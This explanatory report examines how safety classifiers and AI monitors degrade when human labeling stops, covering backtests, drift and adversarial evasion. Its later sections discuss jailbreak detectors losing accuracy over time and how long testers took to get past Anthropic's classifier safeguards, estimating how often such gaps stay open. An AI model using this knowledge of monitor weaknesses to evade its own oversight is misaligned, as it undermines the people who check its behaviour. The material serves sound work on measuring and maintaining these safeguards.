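# What happens to automated safety classifiers when their human labelers are removed

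## What human labelers supply to a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether an item is harmful or breaks a rule, or scores how likely that is. The item may be a post, a video, an email attachment or a request to a chatbot. Social networks use safety classifiers to find hate speech and nudity, security companies to find malware, and AI companies to catch people who want a language model's help with a cyberattack. An AI monitor is a safety classifier that checks the inputs, outputs, actions or internal states of an AI system.

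Nearly all of these programs depend on human judgement. A label is a recorded judgement that an item does or does not break a rule, and a labeler is a person who makes such judgements. Companies also call labelers reviewers, moderators, annotators or analysts. Labeling is expensive, graphic material makes it hard on the people who do it, and they can review only a tiny fraction of what the classifiers handle. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day and estimated that checking them by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. An organisation with a working classifier therefore has reason to ask whether it still needs labelers. The answer depends on what the labels are used for, which includes more than training the classifier.

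### From a written rule to an action

Building a classifier starts with a written rule. Someone has to decide what counts as self-harm content, for instance, and write instructions that two strangers would apply in the same way. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a dated but unusually complete account of how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The team divided undesired content into five categories with graded subcategories, wrote instructions and sent samples to outside annotators. At regular calibration sessions, they reviewed borderline cases and those where the annotators and in-house auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions accordingly.

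The team also had to choose carefully what to label. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a labeler reading at random would read about 2,500 prompts to find one. The team therefore had the current classifier score a large random batch, then sent the labelers a mixture of random items, items that scored as likely violations, and items with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Choosing for human labeling the items expected to improve the classifier most is called active learning. It makes better use of the label budget, the number of human labels an organisation pays for in a given period. About 40% of the items the team picked this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

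Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. When OpenAI's staff tried to break their model before release, they found that it had learned to give high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

The organisation running the classifier picks a threshold, the score above which an item is flagged, and decides what happens to flagged items. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. YouTube acts automatically only when its classifier is highly confident. In most cases it sends the flagged item to a person before acting.

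### Counting the errors

An imaginary platform receives 10 million items a day, of which 10,000 break a rule. Prevalence, the share of all items (or of all views) that break the rule, is 0.1%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, is 80%, so the classifier flags 8,000 violations and misses 2,000. Precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, is 90%. The 8,000 correct flags are therefore 90% of all flags, so the total is 8,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 8,889, and about 889 flags are wrong.

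| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 889 | 8,889 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,989,111 | 9,991,111 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Accuracy is a poor measure for a job like this. The classifier gets 99.97% of items right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9%. Markov and colleagues met the same problem when they audited their annotators, who agreed with the auditors nearly all the time because nearly everything was harmless. For each category, they switched to auditing ten items that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

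Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter threshold gave 95% precision and 70% recall, wrong flags would fall from 889 to about 368, and misses would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm in question, but measuring both kinds of error requires labels on both sides of the threshold.

### Four designs and the labels each one needs

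The program described so far is a trained classifier, the kind that depends most on labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the written rule and has to infer it from labeled examples. If the rule changes, the classifier needs retraining on examples that reflect the change.

A safety classifier's performance depends heavily on where its labels come from. Markov and colleagues first trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, then added 60,000 labeled items from OpenAI's own traffic. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding OpenAI's items raised the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621 and for hate from 0.551 to 0.843. The lower scores are the more relevant ones for an organisation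 that plans to drop its labelers and rely on public data.

A matching bank stores fingerprints of items already judged harmful and is used to catch copies. Each fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the file. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that platforms keep their own banks and that outside bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children maintain others. A bank needs no training, and a single correct label can be enough to take down a million copies. However, a bank can't help with anything that nobody has judged before, and near-copies are also difficult. Meta gives the example of a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar across the top, and a version in which two changed words make it true. The program should catch the screenshot and leave the corrected version alone.

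Another design gives a language model the written policy and an item, and has it reason about whether the item breaks the policy. When the rule changes, someone edits the text. This design still relies on human judgement. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding agreement with human experts and tested the public version against a checked set of labels. The company found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better.

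The last design, the probe, is a small classifier that takes as input another model's activations, the numbers that model already computes as it processes text, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to catch cyberattack requests to Google's language model. They trained the probes on labeled prompts and chose the threshold on a separate labeled set, much as with any trained classifier. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The team got its best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one set-up, to a language model.

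Researchers have not settled how many labels a probe needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples, and found that adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones usually helped. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used just over a million chunks of conversation, all labeled by a model rather than a person, and detection was still improving as they added more.

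The difficulty of the rule probably explains much of this gap. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, while attacking a computer system is hard to distinguish from defending it. Tyagi and Heimersheim also saved labels in training but still needed them for testing, since they could grade their probes only because they had a test set with as many positive examples as negative ones.

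Probes also go out of date when the model they monitor changes, because each one is fitted to a particular model's internals. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes on updated models and measured the chance that a harmful item scores above a harmless one. After fine-tuning (further training of the model), that chance fell by at least five percentage points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in 1% to 3% of cases. Realigning the activations, which required no new labels, repaired all 111 of the stale cases chosen for repair. But Duan still needed labeled test items to find the stale probes and confirm the repair.

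### The jobs labels do

Across these designs, labels do six separate jobs, which respond very differently when the labelers leave.

| Job | What people supply | When they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples of violations and of harmless items | The classifier runs on with old examples |
| Setting the threshold | Labels on items above and below it | The old threshold stays in force |
| Seeding matching banks | The judgement that a new item is harmful | Known copies still match, new entries stop |
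| Measuring errors | Labels on a sample of all traffic | Stops at once |
| Deciding appeals | A second ruling on a single item | Stops at once |
| Settling new cases | A reading of the rule where the text is unclear | Stops at once |

A classifier's threshold suits the mix of items it was set on, and checking whether it still suits a different mix requires fresh labels. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in their own validation data, then kept it fixed while they tried the probe on other data. The probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a collection of coding work and 5.73% of harmless requests in a set of security questions. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in their own test data but 78.7% of harmful requests in the security set.

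Measuring errors takes two kinds of labeled data. One is an ongoing sample of real traffic. For its *Prevalence* figures, Meta has people label a sample of content views, then extrapolates to all views. Sometimes two people label the same view and a third breaks ties. The other is a reference set, which consists of items with carefully checked human labels, kept for testing. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) use a reference set labeled by subject experts to grade both ordinary labelers and language models in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. They warn that an organisation without such a standard faces "silent quality regressions".

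Settling new cases is the job that managers most easily overlook, because labelers do it as part of their other jobs. Roblox gives the same examples to several people, and if they agree less than 80% of the time, it treats the policy or the training as confusing and revises it. Tian and colleagues add that labelers who agree with one another but contradict the experts have probably misread the rule in the same way and need retraining on that point.

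### Losing decisions and losing labels

On a press call in August 2020, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said that when a reviewer makes a decision, automation uses it to learn and to detect "more similar or identical pieces of content" (Facebook, 2020). In this report's terms, the trained classifier detects the similar pieces and the matching bank detects the identical ones. The reviewer's decision is therefore both a ruling on one post and a label that affects posts the reviewer will never see.

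An organisation can lose either human decisions on single items or the labels those decisions provide, and keep the other. In 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta (as Facebook's parent company is now called) automatically removed the post because it had wrongly added the image to a matching bank. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them had succeeded. But Meta didn't use those results as labels to correct the bank, and the image stayed there until the Board took up the case. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described early tests of a sweep that uses appeal results to find such entries.

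In the spring of 2020, Facebook could not always offer appeals. Users could still register that they disagreed with a decision, and staff reviewed these responses in aggregate to find mistakes and restore posts. The moderation system therefore kept some of the information that appeals provide, although users who could not appeal got no second ruling on their own posts.

The number of human reviewers is a poor guide to the supply of useful labels. Before Meta reorganised its review queues, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them trivial, and the company concedes that many of those decisions did little to improve the technology. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a plan to give AI a larger share of enforcement while keeping people in charge of writing policy, training and evaluating the models, measuring performance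 and making the highest-stakes decisions. This is the company's own account of its intentions, but it is sensible to automate more decisions while people continue to supply the labels.

### What stops at once and what fails slowly

The spring of 2020 also showed that measurement can fail before the classifiers do when human reviewers are unavailable. With its reviewers at home, Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content or of adult nudity and sexual activity for the second quarter. YouTube, which estimates the share of views that go to violating videos from a sample that people review, could not get through all its samples for about four weeks. Both companies' classifiers kept running, and Facebook's acted on more hate speech than before, after an expansion of automation. A company that cuts labelers first and watches for trouble afterwards may therefore lose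 the measurements it needs to detect that trouble.

Classifiers already in use need labels too, for reasons Rosen gave a reporter on the August call. Some people keep changing what they post to evade detection, and ordinary language and culture also change, so humans have to keep measuring and tuning the automation. "We need to keep that sort of cycle going," he said, so Facebook had its reduced workforce spend time on measuring and improving its systems as well as on the most harmful reports. He did not say how long this work could safely be paused.

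A frozen classifier is one left in use without further training or adjustment. It keeps scoring items the same way, so its problems come from drift, which is any change over time in the items, how common violations are, or what counts as a violation.

Concept drift occurs when the correct label for the same kind of item changes. Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's policy team, announced such a change on the same call: Facebook would ban blackface used to mock or target Black people, but still allow someone to share a picture of a politician in blackface to criticise him. Suppose a new rule like this turned 2,000 of the imaginary platform's permitted daily items into violations, and the frozen classifier flagged none of them. It would still produce 8,889 flags a day, 8,000 of them correct, so precision would be unchanged, but recall would drop from 80% to 67%.

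Changes in the items and changes in prevalence can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose 4,000 of the platform's 10,000 daily violations move into a new slang, and the classifier catches only 30% of those. It then catches 1,200 violations in the new slang and 4,800 of the rest, for a total of 6,000, and recall falls to 60%. Suppose instead that the slang never appears and violations fall to 7,500 a day. With recall still at 80%, the classifier again catches 6,000. In both cases, adding the usual 889 wrong flags gives 6,889 flags a day at a precision of about 87%. Reviewers could check every flagged item and still not know whether the classifier was failing or the platform was getting safer. The two cases differ only in the nearly ten million items that the classifier did not flag, which include 4,000 missed violations a day in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

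## Estimating how fast a frozen classifier goes out of date

Before committing to freeze a classifier, an organisation that has collected labels for a year or more can run a backtest to estimate how fast the classifier would go out of date. It trains a classifier on the labels it had by some past date, then tests it against the labels that came later. The backtest needs human labels from every month it covers, so it is best run before the labelers leave.

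### Running the backtest

The team sorts its labeled items by posting date and chooses a cutoff. It trains the classifier and sets the threshold using only items from before the cutoff. It then freezes both, tests them on each later month separately, and plots recall and precision against the classifier's age in months since the cutoff.

Later data can leak unnoticed into the estimate when teams choose which version of a classifier to keep. They usually train several versions and keep the one that scores best on a separate batch of labels. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) found that taking this batch from the test year could distort the trend and exaggerate the benefit of retraining, so they took it from the training period. The test items also have to include a random sample of traffic, because recall looks too high when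 it is measured only on reported and flagged items.

One training cutoff isn't enough, because any single test period may be unusually easy or hard. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model on tweets from 2014 to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.675 on tweets from 2015, 0.678 on those from 2018 and 0.778 on those from 2019. Comparing only the first and last years would suggest that the model improved with age. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) arranges its results in a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period, so that an unusually easy or hard period shows up as a column of high or low scores.

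They train each model on all the data up to its cutoff, as a company that keeps its old labels would. Agarwal and Nenkova use training sets of equal size, which better isolates the effect of age. Otherwise, models with later cutoffs would have more data as well as newer data.

### From a decay curve to a date

Suppose the imaginary platform from the previous section can tolerate 3,000 missed violations a day. With 10,000 violations a day, recall must stay at or above 70%. The platform runs a backtest with three cutoffs and gets these invented figures for recall:

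| Age | December cutoff | March cutoff | June cutoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 months | 77% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 months | 74% | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| 7 months | 70% | 73% | 61% | 68% |

On average, recall falls by two percentage points a month and reaches the 70% limit six months after the cutoff. If the platform's newest training labels date from 31 December, that gives it until the end of June. But recall for the classifier with the June cutoff fell from 73% to 66% between the third and fifth months. At that rate of 3.5 points a month, it crossed the limit after 3 + 3 ÷ 3.5, or about 3.9 months, which would move the platform's deadline to late April. Nobody knows in advance how quickly recall will fall over the next six months, so I would plan around the earlier date.

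The classifier starts going out of date from the date of its newest training labels, which may be months before the labelers leave. The estimate is also rough. If each figure in the table is based on 300 labeled violations, a recall of 76% has a margin of error of about five points either way, equivalent to two and a half months of ageing at the average rate. Precision needs a separate curve and limit, because a fall in prevalence can lower it even when recall stays the same.

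Extending the line beyond the oldest age tested is risky, because decay isn't always linear. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested detectors that judge whether an AI agent wrote a change to a program's code. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For GitHub's Copilot agent, a detector trained on data from June 2025 fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 the following May, then recovered to 0.78 by August without being updated. During the low period, fewer of Copilot's changes carried a standard template that its workflow produces. A team that stopped its backtest in May would have concluded that the detector was no longer useful, and one that looked only at July and August would have missed the drop.

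### Why the usual test hides decay

Developers normally shuffle their labeled posts, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training data then includes posts from the same weeks as the test posts, often about the same events. A good score shows that the classifier can handle more posts from the period it was trained on, but a frozen classifier receives only later posts.

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, split five sets of social media posts both randomly and by date, then compared classifiers' scores on the two splits. On English tweets spanning 33 months, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.833 with a random split and 0.663 when trained on the oldest 70% of tweets and tested on the newest 15%. On a set of tweets from just ten days, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.885 and 0.880, as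 one would expect if the passage of time caused the gap.

Performance on abusive tweets fell further than those scores suggest. The recall score, which fell from 82.7% to 65.2%, averages the share of abusive tweets and the share of harmless tweets that the classifier labeled correctly. About a third of the tweets in the 33-month set are abusive. Combined with the accuracy figures, that implies recall on abusive tweets alone fell from roughly three-quarters to roughly a third.

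When data is split by date, a classifier may do worse on later posts simply because they are harder to classify. *Mind the Gap* (2021), a study of language models, controlled for this by comparing a model trained only on older data with one trained on the same amount of data from the whole period, testing both on the same later texts. Only the difference in their performance counts as an effect of old training data.

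### What studies of comments and hate speech found

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) applied that design, training on old data and testing on new, to comment moderation. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020. Moderators had accepted or rejected each one. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the test months and a control on a sample from the whole period. The table gives both classifiers' F1 scores.

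| Month tested | Trained on earlier comments | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

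The older classifier's score fell by 0.18 in seven months, but the control's fell by 0.12, so much of the decline had causes other than the age of the training data. The gap between the two classifiers averaged just under 0.04 from November to February and just under 0.10 from March, when the COVID-19 pandemic came to dominate the news. This gap probably understates the effect of age, because only a third of the control's training data came from the test months.

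In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test block came after the training block and hardly at all when it came before. They concluded that performance can drop markedly within four months. That warning is fair, but the period included a pandemic, and their classifiers used counts of the 3,000 most common words and word pairs, a design that was already old-fashioned. They also cite *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), an Italian study in which a pretrained model lost 0.23 of F1 over six months of test data and an older type of classifier lost 0.28. Both were trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested on tweets from September 2018 onward.

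Two newer studies look similar but provide a different kind of evidence. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, mostly by prompting them with no further training. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years. However, the models' training data ran to 2021 or later, so the study tests neither old training on new posts nor the reverse.

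A change in the sample also explains most of GPT-4o's fall in F1. FLAN-T5-small scored zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it called every post harmless. If so, its scores on harmless posts imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. When fewer posts are hateful, wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags, which lowers F1. By my calculation, that shift alone would lower GPT-4o's F1 from 0.76 to about 0.64, even if it caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones.

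Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, ran the test in reverse, training a model on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 and testing it on tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. F1 was about 0.58 for the two earliest years and 0.90 for the two latest. But a model trained on all ten years also did much worse on the early tweets (0.65 against 0.88), as did GPT-5, which they prompted without fine-tuning. The early tweets are evidently harder to classify, so the time between training and test data can explain only about a quarter of the gap. Even if all the tweets were equally hard, a backward test would probably understate how fast a classifier decays going forward. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found, as Justen and colleagues did, that performance fell more steeply when the test data came after a language model's training data than when it came before.

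AI safety classifiers also get worse over time, though the one good measurement of this shows a modest decline. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to ignore its safety training, and 19,650 ordinary requests, all from 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the figure leaves out deliberate attempts to evade it.

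### A classifier that fell below chance

The steepest fall comes from a classifier unrelated to harm. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) trained a model on three months of Stack Exchange questions from 2024 to predict which questions would get many views, then left it unchanged for 52 weeks. Its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is slightly worse than ranking the questions at random. A second version, which they retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far, mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 and rose to around 0.80 just after each retraining.

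The result shows that a decent classifier can become useless within a year, but there is no reason to expect classifiers for hate speech or malware to decline at the same rate. Popularity depends on fashion, and many of the popular but unfamiliar questions in 2025 were about new AI tools, which barely appeared in the training data.

By contrast, *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) found no sustained decline in a classifier's predictions over 108 weeks. The classifier's ranking scores varied less from week to week than its yes-or-no decisions at a threshold. ROC-AUC measures only ranking, so it can remain stable even when the threshold no longer suits the traffic. This is another reason to plot precision and recall at the threshold in use.

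Retraining does not always restore performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a frozen fraud detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four test periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the frozen one but also declined. An organisation should therefore include a retrained classifier in its backtest to measure how much of the decay new labels would prevent.

### Separating the causes

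A decay curve adds together several kinds of change, and they call for different responses.

New words are the most familiar kind of change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that means the same thing. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models had changes on more than 10%. Old words with new meanings are harder to deal with. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 words, including "snowflake", that have both hateful and ordinary senses. Banning "snowflake" would catch some insults but also many ordinary uses, such as in weather reports, so the classifier needs labeled examples of both. Some people choose such words to escape detection, in which case the speed of change depends partly on the classifier itself.

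New events bring many unfamiliar words and targets at once. In the German comments, "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. A backtest over a quiet year will miss the drop in performance that such events cause. A backtest that includes an election, a war or an epidemic gives a better estimate of how far performance can fall in a bad month, though it can't predict when the next one will come.

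A rule change causes concept drift. Justen and colleagues give the example of a manager who decides to restrict fewer comments. (They use "concept drift" for any change in the data and call this kind "real" concept drift.) Decay studies often deliberately exclude rule changes. Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, and Agarwal and Nenkova chose only tasks for which that is true. Their figures therefore don't measure how fast a classifier goes out of date in an organisation that rewrites its policy twice a year.

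An organisation knows when it changed its own rules, so it can have people relabel a few hundred old items under the current policy and count how many labels change. If 5% of the old violations are now permitted, some of the apparent loss of precision comes from the new rule and will remain even if language stops changing. All the labels in the backtest should follow one version of the rule.

The mix of users can also change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations in English and 50% of those in Portuguese, and three-quarters of violations are in English. Overall recall is 80%. If the platform grows in Brazil until half the violations are in Portuguese, recall falls to 70%, although the classifier is as good in each language as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) works through a similar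 case in which the share of non-violating items that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged changes because the mix of those items changes, even though the classifier does not. Plotting recall separately for each language, region or type of account will reveal such shifts. New labels are most useful for the group that the classifier handles badly, so in this example more English labels would help little.

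### What decays slowly

Classifiers for narrow harms seem to go out of date more slowly than classifiers for broad ones, though the evidence is thin. The smallest loss that Jin and colleagues found over a long period was on Chinese posts labeled only for sexism. The posts spanned eight years, but F1 fell only from 0.775 with a random split to 0.768 with a split by date. On Italian tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims, which spanned 26 months, F1 fell from 0.749 to 0.651. Jin and colleagues suggest that sexist abuse covers fewer topics and so depends less on the news, but they note that the datasets also differed in language and in how the posts were collected. A separate backtest for each rule is a better guide to policy than this one dataset.

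Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text, usually slows decay. Agarwal and Nenkova compared models that sort newspaper articles by section, each trained on articles from the late 1980s and tested on later ones up to 2004. The score of a model with no pretraining fell from 0.597 to 0.480. The score of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, fell about half as much, from 0.842 to 0.782. When the task was to tell whether product reviewers liked the product, RoBERTa's score rose from 0.699 to 0.739.

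These results may overstate how well pretrained models hold up over time, because RoBERTa's general training text dates from after most of the test articles and reviews, so the model could already have learned about the test period. Agarwal and Nenkova found the same trends in the few cases without this overlap, so they doubt that it matters much. Still, a team that backtests a 2026 model on posts from 2024 has the same problem, and should test on posts from after the model's pretraining data ends if it has enough of them.

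Prompting a model without task-specific training removes one source of staleness, old labels. Jin and colleagues prompted an open model with 30 billion parameters to classify the same English tweets. Its F1 was 0.643 on the random test set and 0.715 on the newest tweets, compared with the RoBERTa classifier's 0.663 on the newest tweets. The newest tweets were evidently not inherently harder, which makes it more likely that RoBERTa's drop in performance came from its dated training examples.

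Larger models do not necessarily stay accurate for longer. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found more decay in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 20 million, perhaps because the smaller model never learned the details that go out of date. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the finding can't predict how a large model will behave, but it is a reason to test one.

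A classifier that decays slowly can still perform worse than one that decays quickly. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female portraits in a century of American school yearbooks. The most accurate networks scored about 93% on the years they were trained on and lost nearly 14 points on later years. The simplest network lost only seven points but started at 69%, so it averaged 62% on later years, compared with 79% for the networks that decayed fastest. Pretrained models with their internals frozen lost 8 to 10 points. When the task was sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost around three points, but two of the frozen pretrained models lost about seven. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. For choosing a classifier that will run unchanged for a year, expected recall at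 twelve months is a better measure than the rate of decay.

New labels can improve a classifier even when its performance curve is flat. On the product reviews, RoBERTa had improved without any retraining, but training it on the most recent reviews still raised its score on the final test period from 0.739 to 0.789. A frozen classifier can perform as well as it used to and still miss violations that an updated one would catch, so the backtest should plot both.

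## When the people or AI models being watched change their behaviour

A backtest assumes that later posts would have been the same whichever classifier the platform was running. This is close to true for ordinary slang and news events, but false for a drug seller whose posts the platform keeps removing. The seller rewords them until one stays up, so the wording that survives depends on which classifier was in use.

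During the months a backtest covers, the platform was running newer classifiers than the one being tested, so sellers looked for gaps in those and had no reason to look for gaps in the old one. If the platform actually freezes a classifier, sellers can keep studying it, and every gap they find stays useful. The backtest leaves out that damage, so its estimate is probably too optimistic for any rule that people profit from breaking.

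### What a fixed rule gives away

The theory of this problem, adversarial classification, grew out of spam filtering. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes how spammers learned to disguise the words that triggered filters and to add words typical of ordinary mail. Theorists usually model this as a game between a defender and an adversary. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the defender moves first by training a classifier, and the adversary then produces new data while observing what the classifier can do. The defender therefore has to guess what the adversary will try.

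Evasion can undermine the evader's own goal, however. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (2019) points out that a spammer who changes a message too much no longer has an advertisement. A related theory, strategic classification, covers anyone who alters a classifier's input to get a better decision, as long as they gain more from the decision than they lose by making the change.

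Suppose a post that stays up earns a seller $5, and each rewording that lowers its score by 0.1 costs $2 in lost customers. The seller will pay for two rewordings but not three. With a threshold of 0.8, a post that started at 0.95 drops to 0.75 and escapes. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.6, the classifier catches that post, but it also flags harmless posts that score between 0.6 and 0.8, whose writers had no reason to reword them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) includes such people in its model by assuming that the person facing the classifier is an attacker only with some probability and otherwise behaves as usual.

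Real classifiers are harder to defend than this one, because some changes take almost no effort and lower the score a great deal. Once evaders discover such a change, they use it in their posts. Missed posts then accumulate among the items that the classifier scores as clearly harmless, where labelers who check only flagged and borderline items will never see them.

In theory, a frozen classifier could remain effective if the defender knew how evaders would respond and chose a rule that would still be the best available after they had. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) works out such rules. They can flag an item with some probability instead of always or never, which leaves evaders unsure whether a given wording is safe. But the defender needs a good idea of what evaders can change and how much they value success, and a platform facing thousands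 of strangers rarely has one. The same paper shows that a defender who gets feedback after each decision can learn from it and do nearly as well as the best rule, but on a real platform that feedback consists largely of labels.

### How long a gap stays open

Suppose evaders need E days of trial and error to find a gap in the classifier, and the platform then needs D days to notice it, label examples and deploy a retrained classifier. If this cycle repeats, evaders have a gap to exploit for D ÷ (E + D) of the time. If evaders need 10 days and the platform needs 5, that is a third of the time.

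| Time to find a gap | Platform responds in 5 days | Platform responds in 20 days | No relabeling, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 33% | 67% | 97% |
| 30 days | 14% | 40% | 92% |

While relabeling continues, only the ratio of evasion time to response time matters, so doubling the time it takes to evade the classifier helps as much as halving the team's response time. Once relabeling stops, a classifier that is harder to evade only delays the problem, by 20 days in the table.

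On the imaginary platform from earlier sections, suppose that half of the 10,000 daily violations come from organised sellers and scammers, who share any gap they find. While a gap is open, recall on their posts falls from 80% to 20%, and total misses rise from 2,000 a day to 5,000. If a gap is open a third of the time, misses average 3,000 a day, the most the platform can tolerate. If relabeling stops, misses reach 5,000 a day after the tenth day and stay there. In the backtest, even on the more cautious reading, the platform had nearly four months before it crossed the 3,000 limit.

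This calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that evaders stop searching once they find one gap. If they find a new one every 10 days and nobody closes any, nine gaps are open after three months.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how long testers took to get past the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. The testers were looking for a single method that would work on all eight forbidden questions in a set. Four succeeded against the older system, after an average of 27 hours by their own count, and one succeeded against a newer design after 100 hours. At eight hours a day, those are about 3.4 and 12.5 working days. If Anthropic needed five working days to close a gap, one would be open about 60% of the time in the older system and 29% in the newer one. The 29% figure rests on a single success, and both figures leave out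 testers who found nothing. On the other hand, many attackers searching at once would find a gap sooner than one tester would.

### What people did when platforms blocked them

The best-controlled evidence on coded language comes from 2012, when Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and users began to misspell them. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied 2.4 million posts containing 17 restricted hashtags or any of 672 altered spellings. Over the same period, use of the altered spellings grew rapidly on Instagram but not on Twitter, where the ban did not apply, so it is unlikely that the misspellings were just an internet-wide fashion.

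The spellings also moved further from the originals over the next two years, so a frozen classifier would have fallen behind whatever the cause. Evasion may not be the only cause. Newcomers drove the change, and posts with the more distorted spellings got more likes, which suggests that the spellings had become a sign of membership.

Posts that used altered hashtags to get round the ban discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Recall weights every missed post equally, so it would understate the harm of missing posts like these.

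Coded language now extends beyond spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how innocent images and sounds, sometimes after a cultural event, acquire a meaning within the pro-eating disorder community that outsiders don't notice. Retraining a classifier on old labels cannot teach it that a picture's meaning changed last month, so someone who knows the community has to label the picture.

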